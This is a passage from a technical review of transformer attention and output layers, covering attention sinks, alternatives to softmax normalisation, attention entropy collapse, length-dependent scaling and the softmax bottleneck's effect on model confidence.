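The main theorem covers models with one layer of softmax attention. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every model with error at most η gives the first token a weight of at least 1 − ε at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random sequences. For example, if ε and δ are both 0.01, a sufficiently accurate model gives the first token at least 99% of the weight at all those positions in at least 99% of sequences.

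The proof starts at the first position, where the head can attend only to the first token. The target there is zero, so the first token's value vector can be at most η long. Suppose an ordinary token, x, comes second. The target is zero again, so x's contribution to the output can be at most 2η long. If η is 0.001 and the head gives x a weight of 0.1, then x's value vector can be at most 0.02 long, which means the head must nearly erase x's content to give it that much weight.

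But the head uses the same value vector for x when the next token is a trigger, and in that case it must output half of x plus half of the trigger. Suppose two sequences differ only in the content of x. If the head has nearly erased that content, the two outputs can differ noticeably only in how much of the trigger's value vector they contain, so they differ along a single direction. The content of x can vary in at least two directions, so the head cannot match both targets. An accurate model must therefore give x almost no weight when there is no trigger, so the first token gets nearly all the weight.

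The argument extends to longer sequences because adding a token to a softmax can only lower the weights of the others. If x gets a weight of 0.1 in a long sequence, it gets at least that much in the short one. Ran-Milo notes that the proof works for any attention mechanism that has this property and whose weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount.

The conflict disappears if all the weights can be zero. Ran-Milo constructs a head that replaces the softmax with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and then divides the results by the number of tokens after the first. The score is 1 when the current token is the trigger and the token it attends to is not the first, and 0 otherwise. If the trigger is in position 4, tokens 2, 3 and 4 each get a weight of one-third, which gives exactly the required average. At every other position, all the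 weights and the output are zero.

Trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. Across 1,000 test sequences of 16 tokens, a softmax model put nearly all of its attention weight on the first token at non-trigger positions. A ReLU model reached comparable accuracy with almost no weight on that token.

The theorem is weaker evidence about real language models than about this task. Its proof covers networks made only of attention layers, but real transformers also have feed-forward layers, which might later cancel part of an unwanted contribution. For networks with several attention layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. In one trained network with four layers and four heads per layer, one head gave the first token almost no weight.

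The theorem also doesn't specify how small the error must be, and the task requires an output of exactly zero. Language models are trained to predict text, which may still work with a little noise from idle heads. So the theorem shows that normalisation can make a sink necessary, but not that it caused the sinks in Llama or Gemma.

### Other explanations for sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much the tokens' information mixes. Each attention layer blends the tokens' vectors, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Heads that add almost nothing slow this down. This explanation is compatible with Ran-Milo's, since in both the sink switches a head off, but it gives a different reason why that helps.

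This account predicts more sinks in models that train on longer texts, because longer texts contain more tokens to blend. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces had essentially no sinks, and those trained on longer pieces had many, although the losses were comparable. Forced attention alone does not easily explain this difference, because a 128-token passage must also contain many points where a given head has nothing relevant to attend to.

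A third account traces sinks to the training process. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analysed a simplified head in which training adjusts one list of scores and one set of value vectors. Varre et al. proved that training with a cross-entropy loss moves all of the weight to a single token, even though many combinations of scores and values would solve the task, including ones that spread the weight evenly. A token whose value is slightly more useful gets more weight, and a token with more weight gets larger updates to its value, so a small initial lead keeps growing.

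In that simplified model, the winning token's value vector grows, whereas a typical sink has a small one. The result therefore explains why attention concentrates on one token better than it explains why that token contributes so little. It also weakens a popular piece of evidence that heads need a sink in order to add nothing. Varre and colleagues found that a sink formed with softmax attention but not with two unnormalised alternatives, and Guo, Pai and colleagues found that ReLU attention removed the sink in their copying task. We would also expect both findings if the softmax merely makes training favour one token.

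### Designs that let a head add nothing

Miller's remedy is to add one to the denominator of the softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is equivalent to giving every head an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. The ratios between the weights stay the same, but their total can be anywhere between zero and one. The weights add up to 0.97 for scores of 3, 2 and 1, but only 0.0014 for scores of −7, −8 and −9, so in the second case the head adds almost nothing. Miller proposed this change to remove the extreme internal values that make models hard to compress, and he published it without experiments.

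OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which it released in 2025, use a version in which training sets the constant. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, give the formula:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $s$ is a number that each head learns. An ordinary head computes exactly the same output if it has a sink with a constant score of $s$ and a value vector of zero. The gpt-oss design therefore builds in the sink that other models have to learn, so no real token has to serve as one.

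Bae and colleagues object that $s$ is the same for every input, which limits how far a head can adjust its total weight, although the total still varies with the scores. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a learned $s$, the first token received less attention than in an ordinary model, but still a substantial amount.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes an experiment with a different result. Researchers gave each head of a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, and the sinks disappeared. The difference may arise because a learned key gives each query its own score, so the threshold can vary from token to token.

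Gated attention keeps the ordinary softmax and multiplies the head's output by a gate, a number or set of numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes the gate from the current token's hidden vector $x$ with a learned matrix $W$ and a sigmoid function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$:

$$\text{output} = \sigma(Wx) \cdot \sum_i w_i v_i$$

A gate near zero switches the head off, whatever its weights are. Bae and colleagues report that the developers of this design compared several places for the gate and found that this one reliably improved performance. It also reduced the influence of the first token. However, the gate doesn't use the head's scores. It can switch off a bracket head throughout an English article, but it can respond to a missing bracket in code only if earlier layers have already recorded the bracket's absence in the hidden vector.

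Sigmoid attention drops the normalisation and computes each token's weight from its own score alone, as $w_i = \sigma(z_i)$ in the simplest version. A token with a score of −7 therefore always gets a weight of 0.0009. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* showed that sigmoid attention can prevent attention sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters, as Guo, Pai and colleagues note.

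Elastic-Softmax, the proposal of Fu and colleagues, subtracts a little from every weight after the softmax and sets any negative results to zero:

$$w_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\text{softmax}(z)_i + \frac{\tau}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and $\tau$ is a number that each head learns, starting from −1. With four tokens and $\tau$ at −1, each token loses 0.25 from its softmax weight. If their scores are equal, the softmax gives each token 0.25, so all the final weights are zero. If the softmax gives them 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first keeps 0.45 and the others drop to zero.

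Unlike the added constant, Elastic-Softmax does not respond to the overall level of the scores, because the softmax has already reduced them to their differences. Four tokens that all match very well also get zero weight. A token that matches poorly keeps its weight of 0.45 if the other three match even worse. The next table compares the total weight each design assigns to $n$ tokens with equal scores.

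| Design | Total weight if all match very badly | Total weight if all match very well |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 1 | 1 |
| Added one, or learned constant | near 0 | near 1 |
| Gated attention | 1, then multiplied by the gate | 1, then multiplied by the gate |
| Sigmoid attention | near 0 | near $n$ |
| Elastic-Softmax with $\tau$ = −1 | 0 | 0 |

### Does removing forced attention improve a model?

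Fu and colleagues tested Elastic-Softmax as part of a larger design called Lazy Attention, which also adds learned biases for the distance between tokens. They trained models with 340 million parameters and measured their average accuracy on eight benchmarks of language understanding and common sense. They also measured prediction error on Wikipedia text using perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better.

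Their results include two versions of the design with one part removed. "− Elastic" replaces Elastic-Softmax with the ordinary softmax and keeps the distance biases. "− Positional" removes the biases and keeps Elastic-Softmax. Together with the full design and an ordinary transformer, they cover all four combinations of the two parts.

| Version | Normalisation | Distance biases | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
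|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Softmax | No | 47.29% | 25.76 |
| "− Positional" | Elastic-Softmax | No | 47.89% | 25.58 |
| "− Elastic" | Softmax | Yes | 48.39% | 24.59 |
| Full Lazy Attention | Elastic-Softmax | Yes | 48.01% | 25.32 |

With the distance biases in place, Elastic-Softmax lowered average accuracy by 0.38 points and worsened perplexity. Ordinary softmax did better on five of the eight benchmarks, worse on two and equally well on one. Without the biases, Elastic-Softmax appears to have raised average accuracy by 0.60 points, if the ordinary transformer was otherwise the same. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that removing Elastic-Softmax sometimes gives slightly higher averages. Their main defense is that it sets more than half of the attention weights to zero and removes the sink.

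A separate comparison with shorter texts also gave mixed results. Elastic-Softmax cut the first token's average share of attention from 5.46% to 0.18%. Average accuracy rose from 45.48% to 45.70%, but the loss also rose, from 2.62 to 2.64. The ordinary model had only a weak sink, so this comparison is limited evidence of what large models would gain.

The results also depended on how the subtraction was set up. When $\tau$ started at 0 instead of −1, the first token kept 4.15% of the attention. Fu and colleagues think this is because the model came to rely on a sink early in training and kept using it. When they subtracted a learned amount that did not shrink with the number of tokens, the loss rose to 2.75 and accuracy fell to 43.83%.

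Sigmoid attention did slightly worse than the ordinary transformer in the main experiment, with an average accuracy of 46.60% against 47.29%. Bae and colleagues' own design multiplies the softmax weights by a factor that depends on the input and adds a small equal amount to each. They report that it consistently improved downstream performance over both the ordinary softmax and the learned constant. Since the design also adjusts the weights in other ways, these gains don't show how much forced attention alone hurts performance.

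In Fu and colleagues' experiments, removing the constraint that attention weights sum to one had small and mixed effects. If the constraint did serious damage, removing it should help clearly and consistently. The results therefore suggest that a sink does fairly little harm as a workaround, at least in small models.

### When the workaround fails

For attention, the evidence supports the first half of claim 1. Normalisation discards the overall level of the scores, and Ran-Milo's task shows that this can constrain what a head computes. But a sink with a steady score restores a threshold, so a head can still respond to how well the best token matches. Losing the level therefore doesn't by itself make the head pass on irrelevant content as if it were relevant.

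The workaround depends on having a suitable token. Barbero and colleagues trained one small model with the opening marker always first. When they left the marker out at test time, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The typical probability of the correct token therefore fell from about 7% to 0.05%. A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink, and adding or removing a marker barely changed its loss.

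Fu and colleagues found another weak point by giving models a text of one word repeated over and over. Llama 2 and Bloom lost their sinks and spread their attention smoothly over the text, probably because nothing distinguished the first token from the rest. The gpt-oss model, which uses learned constants, kept its sink.

These failures show that forced attention can matter when the sink is missing, and the first shows that predictions can become much worse. They don't show overconfidence, because the loss rises whether a model puts too much probability on a wrong token or spreads its probability too widely. Removing the marker also gave the model a kind of input that was absent from its training, which may explain some of the damage.

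Sinks may reduce overreaction to slight evidence. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the hidden vectors of the other tokens changed. The vectors changed much more when the researchers removed the opening marker. When the marker is present, many heads put their weight on it, so they pass on little of any change elsewhere in the text. The experiment didn't measure the model's answers, but its result is evidence against the idea that sinks make a model too sensitive.

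Some researchers connect sinks with wrong answers. Su and colleagues write that sinks make hallucinations (answers with invented content) worse. Much of their evidence comes from models that take images as well as text. In one study they describe, moving attention from uninformative to informative parts of an image reduced hallucinations. Ran-Milo cites work in which attackers used sinks to induce hallucinations in image-and-text models, and other work in which sinks drew attention away from useful tokens and affected accuracy.

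None of these findings establishes that forced attention causes overconfident answers. They concern how often a model is wrong, and a model can make more mistakes without becoming overconfident if its confidence falls too. They also concern cases where attention should have gone to relevant tokens, rather than cases where no relevant token exists.

A direct test would compare confidence with accuracy on the same questions in two models that differ only in whether their attention weights must sum to one. Fu and colleagues trained suitable pairs but reported only accuracy, prediction error and attention weights. Even a positive result would be weak evidence about the softmax at the output. The output has no equivalent of a sink with an empty value vector, because whichever token the program draws there becomes part of the text. Miller proposed his change only for attention and accepted the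 ordinary softmax at the output for a related reason, that it serves a different purpose there.

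## Attention that sharpens or flattens

Even when some of the earlier tokens are relevant, the attention weights can misstate how much more relevant one token is than another. If a head's scores are large, a token with a slight lead can get nearly all the weight, as claim 2 predicts. In a long text, a token with a clear lead can instead get almost no weight because so many others share the total.

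### Why heads divide their scores

With random queries and keys of 64 entries, unscaled attention scores have a typical size of about 8, so the scores of two tokens typically differ by about 11. With only two tokens, a gap of 11 gives the higher-scoring token 99.998% of the weight, so an untrained head would put almost all its weight on one token by chance. It would also learn slowly, because saturated weights barely respond to changes in the scores. Dividing the scores by 8, the square root of 64, cuts the gap to about 1.4 and the higher-scoring token's weight to 80%.

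The divisor is fixed, but the queries and keys change during training. If a query and a key point in the same direction, the products of their entries add up instead of cancelling, and the score after division is about 8. If the entries of both vectors also triple, each product becomes nine times as large, and the score rises to about 72.

Some of this growth is necessary. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores has an upper limit proportional to the sizes of its query and key matrices. Most models normalise the hidden vectors before they reach the head, so a head can become very selective only if those matrices are large enough.

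### Attention entropy collapse

Entropy, $-\sum_i w_i \log w_i$, measures how evenly a head spreads its weights. It is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally, or 6.9 for 1,000 tokens. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked entropy during training on images, speech and text. When entropy fell close to zero, the loss tended to oscillate or diverge.

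They also proved a minimum entropy for a given σ, a number that combines the size of the query and key matrices with the size of the inputs. Entropy is lowest when one token's score exceeds all the others by about σ. For 1,000 tokens, their formula gives a minimum of 6.4 when σ is 5, 0.48 when it is 10 and 0.005 when it is 15. A moderate increase in σ can therefore move a head from nearly even weights to placing almost all its weight on one token, but a head with a large σ can still give every token a similar score.

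To test whether low attention entropy causes unstable training or is only a symptom of it, Zhai and colleagues lowered the entropy in an image classifier by cutting the attention temperature to a tenth of normal. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy dropped to almost zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, the same cut lowered entropy less and the network recovered, though it ended with lower accuracy than an undisturbed one. Sharp attention can therefore cause instability, but the effect depends on the stage of training.

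Vaswani and colleagues worried that saturation would make gradients too small, while Zhai and colleagues found that entropy collapse tends to come with gradients that are too large. Both can happen when the score scale is large, because a head's attention weights hardly change with its scores when one score is far above the rest, but change sharply when the top scores are nearly equal. Large keys also magnify the effect of any change to the query matrix, and large queries do the same for the key matrix.

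Their remedy, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor and multiplies it by a single learned number, so that training adjusts the matrix's overall size separately from its direction. When they tried eight combinations of training settings on an image classifier, training diverged under seven of them with the ordinary method and under none with σReparam.

### Normalising, capping and clipping

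Developers of large language models use several more direct ways to control the scores. The most common is query-key normalisation, which rescales every query and key so that its entries have a typical size of 1. With 64 entries, each vector then has length 8, and the score after division by 8 lies between −8 and 8. Most versions also multiply the entries by learned factors, so the scores can still leave this range.

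How large attention scores can grow depends on which entries the model normalises together. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that followed OLMo 3, an open language model, in normalising all the heads in a layer as one long vector. Its scores kept growing because a few heads could take up most of the vector's permitted length. In a layer of 32 heads with 64 entries each, a single head could in principle reach a score of 256. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth.

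Soft-capping, which Google's Gemma 2 uses, replaces each attention score $z$ with $c\tanh(z/c)$, which never exceeds the cap $c$. With a cap of 50, a score of 10 becomes 9.9, while scores of 100 and 200 become 48.2 and 49.97. Soft-capping therefore nearly eliminates differences between very large scores while leaving those between small scores almost unchanged.

QK-Clip, which Moonshot AI introduced with its Kimi K2 model, changes the query and key matrices instead. After a training step, it checks the largest score $S$ in each head. If $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, it multiplies each of the head's two matrices by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$. With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, this halves both matrices and reduces every score in the head to a quarter of its value. *Motif 3* (2026) applied QK-Clip to another large language model every ten steps, with a threshold of 100 for most of the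 training and 200 for the stage with texts of 256,000 tokens.

Kimi K2 and Motif 3 both used Muon, a training algorithm that seems particularly prone to excessive growth in attention scores. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes a "MaxLogit explosion", in which the largest score grows steadily, often almost linearly, and brings overly peaked attention and gradient spikes. Clipping does not always keep training stable. In *Musec* (2026), small GPT models trained with Muon and clipping had a less stable loss than those trained with a rival method, and two of the three sizes failed to converge at the highest learning rate.

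*Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) compared these methods on models of about 1 billion parameters. At the lowest of three learning rates, all performed similarly. At the highest, clipping was unstable and query-key normalisation worked well. Slowing down the updates to the query and key matrices also kept training stable, which suggests that how fast scores change matters as well as how large they are. These runs lasted only 5,000 steps, so they may have missed problems that build up slowly.

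All of these methods aim to stabilise training, and they still allow sharp attention. A token that scores 10 higher than each of 1,000 others gets 96% of the weight, and a threshold of 100 permits much larger gaps. *DriveZero* (2026), which concerns a driving system rather than a language model, reports a largest score of 5,125 with normalised queries and keys and 995 with clipping. A large score does not prove that attention is sharp, however, because the weights depend only on the gaps between scores.

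### A fixed lead in a growing text

If one token scores 5 points above all the others, which are tied, its attention weight is $e^5/(e^5+n)$, where $n$ is the number of other tokens and $e^5$ is about 148. It gets 94% of the weight among 10 others, 13% among 1,000, and 0.15% among 100,000. To keep 94%, it would need a lead of 9.6 points among 1,000 others and 14.2 among 100,000.

The relevant token still gets 148 times as much weight as any other token, so the head preserves the order of the tokens and the odds between them, but the relevant token's share of the output shrinks as more tokens are added. Suppose the value vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, so that the other tokens' contributions mostly cancel. With 1,000 other tokens, the relevant token contributes a vector of length 0.13 and the others add noise of length 0.03. With 100,000, the relevant token contributes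 only 0.0015 and the noise is 0.003, so a later layer would have trouble finding the relevant content.

Veličković and colleagues proved that this flattening is unavoidable when the scores are bounded. If the difference between the highest and lowest possible score is δ, then with $n$ tokens in total and a temperature of 1, every weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \le w_i \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

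The upper limit on a token's attention weight comes from giving that token the highest possible score and the rest the lowest. The upper and lower limits both shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The bound applies to transformers because their vocabulary is finite, which confines the token vectors to a limited region. Since each layer is continuous and attention only averages, the vectors and the scores stay within a range that doesn't depend on the length of the text. The result covers heads that attend to the whole text, but not those restricted to a fixed number of recent tokens.

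Flattening matters sooner when the spread, δ, is smaller. Veličković and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found spreads from 2.3 to 14.8 across its heads, averaging 5.7. In a text of that length, a head with the average spread can give a single token at most 7% of the weight, while a head with a spread of 14.8 can give it up to 99.8%. For the latter head, the bound does not fall below half until the text passes 5 million tokens. In Gemma 7B, the largest spread was 32.7. Under the theorem, every such head must eventually flatten, but the sharpest may not do so at any length in use today.

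Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) showed in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* that, when scores are bounded, attention weights shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This still happens if the exponential is replaced with another smooth positive function that doesn't depend on the length of the text. The weights shrink because they are divided by a total that gains a term with every token. Attention without normalisation, such as sigmoid attention, avoids the problem.

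They also looked for the flattening in GPT-2 as it processed *War and Peace*. In each head, they took the tokens with the highest weights and measured how far the weighted sum of their vectors lay from the remaining tokens' vectors. Once the group included about 6% of the text, these distances no longer differed detectably from those expected for a random group. This geometric result doesn't establish how much the loss of separation hurt GPT-2's predictions.

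### Sharpening a head after training

Veličković and colleagues tested the effect by training a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items and then gave it larger ones. They also tried an adaptive temperature, which lowers the temperature when the weights are too even. The program computes the weights, measures their entropy, looks up a temperature of at most 1 from a fitted curve, and computes the weights again. For an entropy of 2, the curve gives a temperature of about 0.48, which roughly doubles every gap between scores.

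| Items in the set | Accuracy, ordinary softmax | Accuracy, adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The network's attention weights did flatten on larger sets, but that is probably not the only reason its accuracy fell. The items came from the same distribution at every size, so the two largest would usually be closer together in a bigger set, and the head would more often give the wrong one the top score. The small gains from adaptive temperature fit this explanation. Veličković and colleagues rejected a temperature of zero, which gives all the weight to the top score, because a head that scored the wrong item highest would then ignore the right one completely.

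They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B on 30 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, with adaptive temperature in every head. This model beat the ordinary version on nearly all of them. Here the model had to be trained with adaptive temperature, because adding it only after training did not work well. Numbers in these tasks often span several tokens, so a head that concentrates on one token misses part of the number.

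Lowering the temperature also makes a head whose top scores are nearly tied react more strongly to small changes in those scores. Mudarisov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between separating tokens and keeping training stable. They give the maximum sensitivity as $1/(4T)$, which is correct for one weight's response to its own score, but Nair proves a limit of $1/(2T)$ for all the weights together.

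### Making the scale depend on length

If flattening comes from the number of tokens, a head can counter it by multiplying its scores by a factor that grows with that number. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) uses the factor $s \log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is a number that each head learns. The exponential of a score $z$ is then $n^{sz}$ instead of $e^z$, so the highest-scoring token's advantage over the others grows with $n$.

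This creates a threshold at $1/s$. If a token leads all others by more than $1/s$, its weight approaches 1 as the text grows, but with a smaller lead its weight still fades. The table uses $s = 0.43$, so the threshold is about 2.3.

| Other tokens | Lead of 5, ordinary | Lead of 5, scaled | Lead of 1, ordinary | Lead of 1, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 95% | 21% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 99.96% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
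| 100,000 | 0.15% | over 99.99% | 0.003% | 0.14% |

Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then tested whether they could retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in longer texts. The scaled version did so fairly reliably in texts about ten times as long as those in training. The ordinary version failed beyond short texts, and in texts of 8,000 tokens none of its heads gave the number much attention. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of flattening, because Nakanishi also changed a position-encoding setting for the long texts without retraining the models. This change alone hurt the ordinary model even on short texts.

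*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) separates the effect of length from the effect of scale more clearly. In its retrieval tests, multiplying all scores by 1.5 worked better than leaving them unchanged, and a factor that grew with the logarithm of the position worked better still. A general increase in sharpness therefore explains only part of the gain.

Researchers disagree about how fast the scale should grow. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model in which $\log n$ is exactly right. If the scale grows more slowly than that, all the tokens' vectors collapse towards one direction, and if it grows faster, each token attends only to itself. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) assumes that scores follow a bell curve and derives a factor that grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. Models using this factor could handle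 texts at least 16 times as long as those in training. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) gives the right factor as $n^{2/(d-1)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens in 64 dimensions would then raise the scale by only 16%, compared with 67% for $\log n$.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, attribute the disagreement to the different scores each analysis assumes. They count how many tokens, $N(t)$, have a score within $t$ of the highest, and prove that the critical scale is the largest value of $\log N(t)/t$. The top tokens get nearly equal weights when the scale is far below this value, and one token gets nearly all the weight when it is far above. If one token scores 5 higher than $n-1$ tied rivals, the critical scale is $\log n / 5$, which is 0.48 with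 10 rivals, 1.4 with 1,000 and 2.3 with 100,000. An ordinary head's scale of 1 is above the first value and below the other two, which is why the leader's weight fell from 94% to 13% and then 0.15%.

Hayase and Karakida tested this on Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. For longer texts, the model's developers multiply the attention scores by a factor proportional to $\log n$, which is 1.15 at 32,768 tokens. They found that the square of this factor, 1.33, gave better predictions at that length. In a small GPT model that learned its own factor for each position, the best fit was close to $\sqrt{\log n}$. The choice of curve may partly explain the result for the small model, because Nakanishi's earlier fit included a constant and theirs did not. Still, their estimates from the attention scores alone correctly indicated faster growth than $\log n$ for Qwen and slower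 growth for the small model.

### What this means for claim 2

The score scale and the number of tokens together determine whether attention exaggerates a small difference between scores. In this table, one token's raw score is 0.5 higher than each of the others, before the head multiplies the scores by its scale.

| Other tokens | Even share | Scale 1 | Scale 10 | Scale 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
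| 10 | 9% | 14% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 13% | over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.15% | 99.98% |

An attention head with a scale of 10 puts almost all its weight on the highest-scoring token in a short prompt, but almost none on it in a very long one. Amplification is therefore not a general property of softmax attention. A trained model contains heads both above and below their critical scale, so Claim 2 needs evidence that the relevant heads are above theirs at the text length in question.

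Even in a head above its critical scale, the softmax step itself does not magnify small changes in the final scores. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) proves that the absolute changes in the weights add up to no more than the largest absolute change in any score. If an edit to the prompt changes no score by more than 0.1, at most 5% of the weight can move between tokens.

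Flat attention doesn't guarantee a cautious answer either. A head that spreads its attention thinly across a long document passes on almost nothing from the one relevant sentence, and the rest of the model may then produce a familiar but wrong answer with high confidence. Nakanishi's retrieval tests measured whether the models found the number, but not how much probability they gave to wrong numbers.

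## The rank limit of the output layer

Claim 3 is based on the fact that the hidden vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so the model cannot produce every possible set of probabilities. Whether this leads to overconfidence depends on what the model predicts when it cannot produce the correct probabilities.

### The softmax bottleneck theorem

The logarithms of the true token probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. A perfect language model would reproduce the whole table. Yang and colleagues proved that a model whose hidden vector has $d$ entries can produce only some such tables, a limit they called the softmax bottleneck.

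Each logit is a sum of $d$ products, one for each entry of the hidden vector. The row of logits for a context is therefore a weighted sum of $d$ rows, with the entries of the hidden vector as the weights. The first of these rows lists the first entry of every token's output vector, the second lists the second entry, and so on. The rows are part of the output layer, so they are the same for every context.

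Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

The number subtracted is the same for every token in the row, so subtracting it adds a multiple of one more fixed row, a row of ones. Every row of the model's table is therefore a weighted sum of the same $d+1$ fixed rows.

The rank of a table is the smallest number of fixed rows that can produce all of its rows in this way, so the model's table has a rank of at most $d+1$. If the true table has a higher rank, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. Enlarging the rest of the network or training it for longer cannot change this.

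Nobody can compute the rank of the true table for a natural language. Yang and colleagues argued that the rank is probably high because the next word depends on the context in so many ways. "North", for example, is often followed by "Korea" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They thought the rank could be as high as the number of tokens.

Even if they are right, the theorem doesn't give the size of the errors. Adding a tiny random number to every cell of a low-rank table almost always gives it the highest possible rank, but the original table is still an excellent approximation of the new one. The practical question is how small a model can make the errors.

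### King, woman, man and queen

A case with four tokens shows what a model does when it cannot match the truth. In many models, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "man" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "queen" and "woman". Suppose it is exactly the same, so that the four vectors form a parallelogram. Then the vectors for "king" and "woman" add up to the same total as those for "man" and "queen". The same is true of their logits, whatever the hidden vector is:

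$$z_{\text{king}} + z_{\text{woman}} = z_{\text{man}} + z_{\text{queen}}$$

Taking exponentials and dividing both sides by the square of the softmax's denominator gives

$$p_{\text{king}}\, p_{\text{woman}} = p_{\text{man}}\, p_{\text{queen}}$$

Suppose the text is "One portrait showed a king and the other a woman. The thief took the one of the", and the true probability of the next word is 50% for "king" and 50% for "woman". The left side of the equation would be 0.25, but the right side would be 0 because "man" and "queen" have zero probability, so the model cannot produce this split.

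The best the model can do is give all four words 25%. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the product of the probabilities of "king" and "woman" is as large as possible. The other pair must have the same product, and the four probabilities can't add up to more than one, so the product is at most 1/16, which it reaches when all four are equal. The loss is then log 4, or 1.39, compared with 0.69 for the true distribution. Here the rank limit makes the model underconfident, because it gives "king" 25% instead of 50% and assigns half of its probability to two wrong words.

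Chang and McCallum (2022) identified this type of failure in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*. They observed that a single hidden vector cannot be close to the vectors of all the likely next words if the vectors of other words lie between them. When the vectors for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" form a parallelogram, the midpoint between "king" and "woman" is also the midpoint between "man" and "queen", so a hidden vector that suits the first pair suits the second equally well.

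Adding entries to the hidden vector helps only if training uses them to move the four token vectors out of the parallelogram. Real token vectors form only approximate parallelograms, which loosens the limit somewhat. To give "king" and "woman" 49.5% each and the other two words 0.5% each, the sum of the logits for "king" and "woman" must exceed the sum for the other two by 9.2. If the corresponding sums of token vectors differ by a vector of length 1, the hidden vector needs a component of 9.2 in that direction. If the difference has a length of only 0.1, the component must be 92. A hidden vector with 4,096 entries of typical size 1 has a length of 64, so it can have a component of 9.2 but not 92.

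### The same limit can raise or lower confidence

The parallelogram equation makes royalty and sex independent, so the probability of "king" must equal the total probability of the royal words times the total probability of the male words. In the best fit, both totals match those of the true distribution. The table shows the best fit for three true distributions.

| True probabilities of king, woman, man, queen | Best fit | Highest probability |
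|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | falls from 50% to 25% |
| 70%, 30%, 0%, 0% | 49%, 9%, 21%, 21% | falls from 70% to 49% |
| 40%, 0%, 30%, 30% | 49%, 9%, 21%, 21% | rises from 40% to 49% |

In the last row, the rank limit causes overconfidence. But the model produces the same probabilities in the row above, where it is underconfident by a larger amount. When this model gives "king" 49% and the other words the shares shown, the true probability of "king" could be anything from 40% to 70%.

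Entropy, the measure of spread used earlier for attention weights, is 1.22 for the best fit in both of the last two rows, compared with true values of 0.61 and 1.09. The best fit is therefore more spread out than the true distribution in both cases, even though its highest probability is too high in one of them.

This holds for any output layer of the kind described here, at any rank. Let $q_i$ be the true probabilities in some context and $p_i$ the model's. The average loss is

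$$L = \log \sum_j \exp(z_j) - \sum_i q_i z_i$$

If the model already has the best possible hidden vector for this context, making that vector slightly longer or shorter cannot reduce the loss. Changing its length multiplies all the logits by the same factor, and setting the slope of the loss with respect to that factor to zero gives

$$\sum_i p_i z_i = \sum_i q_i z_i$$

We can therefore replace $q_i$ with $p_i$ in the formula for the loss, which turns it into the entropy of the model's distribution. The average loss is never lower than the entropy of the true distribution, so the model's entropy is at least as high as the true entropy.

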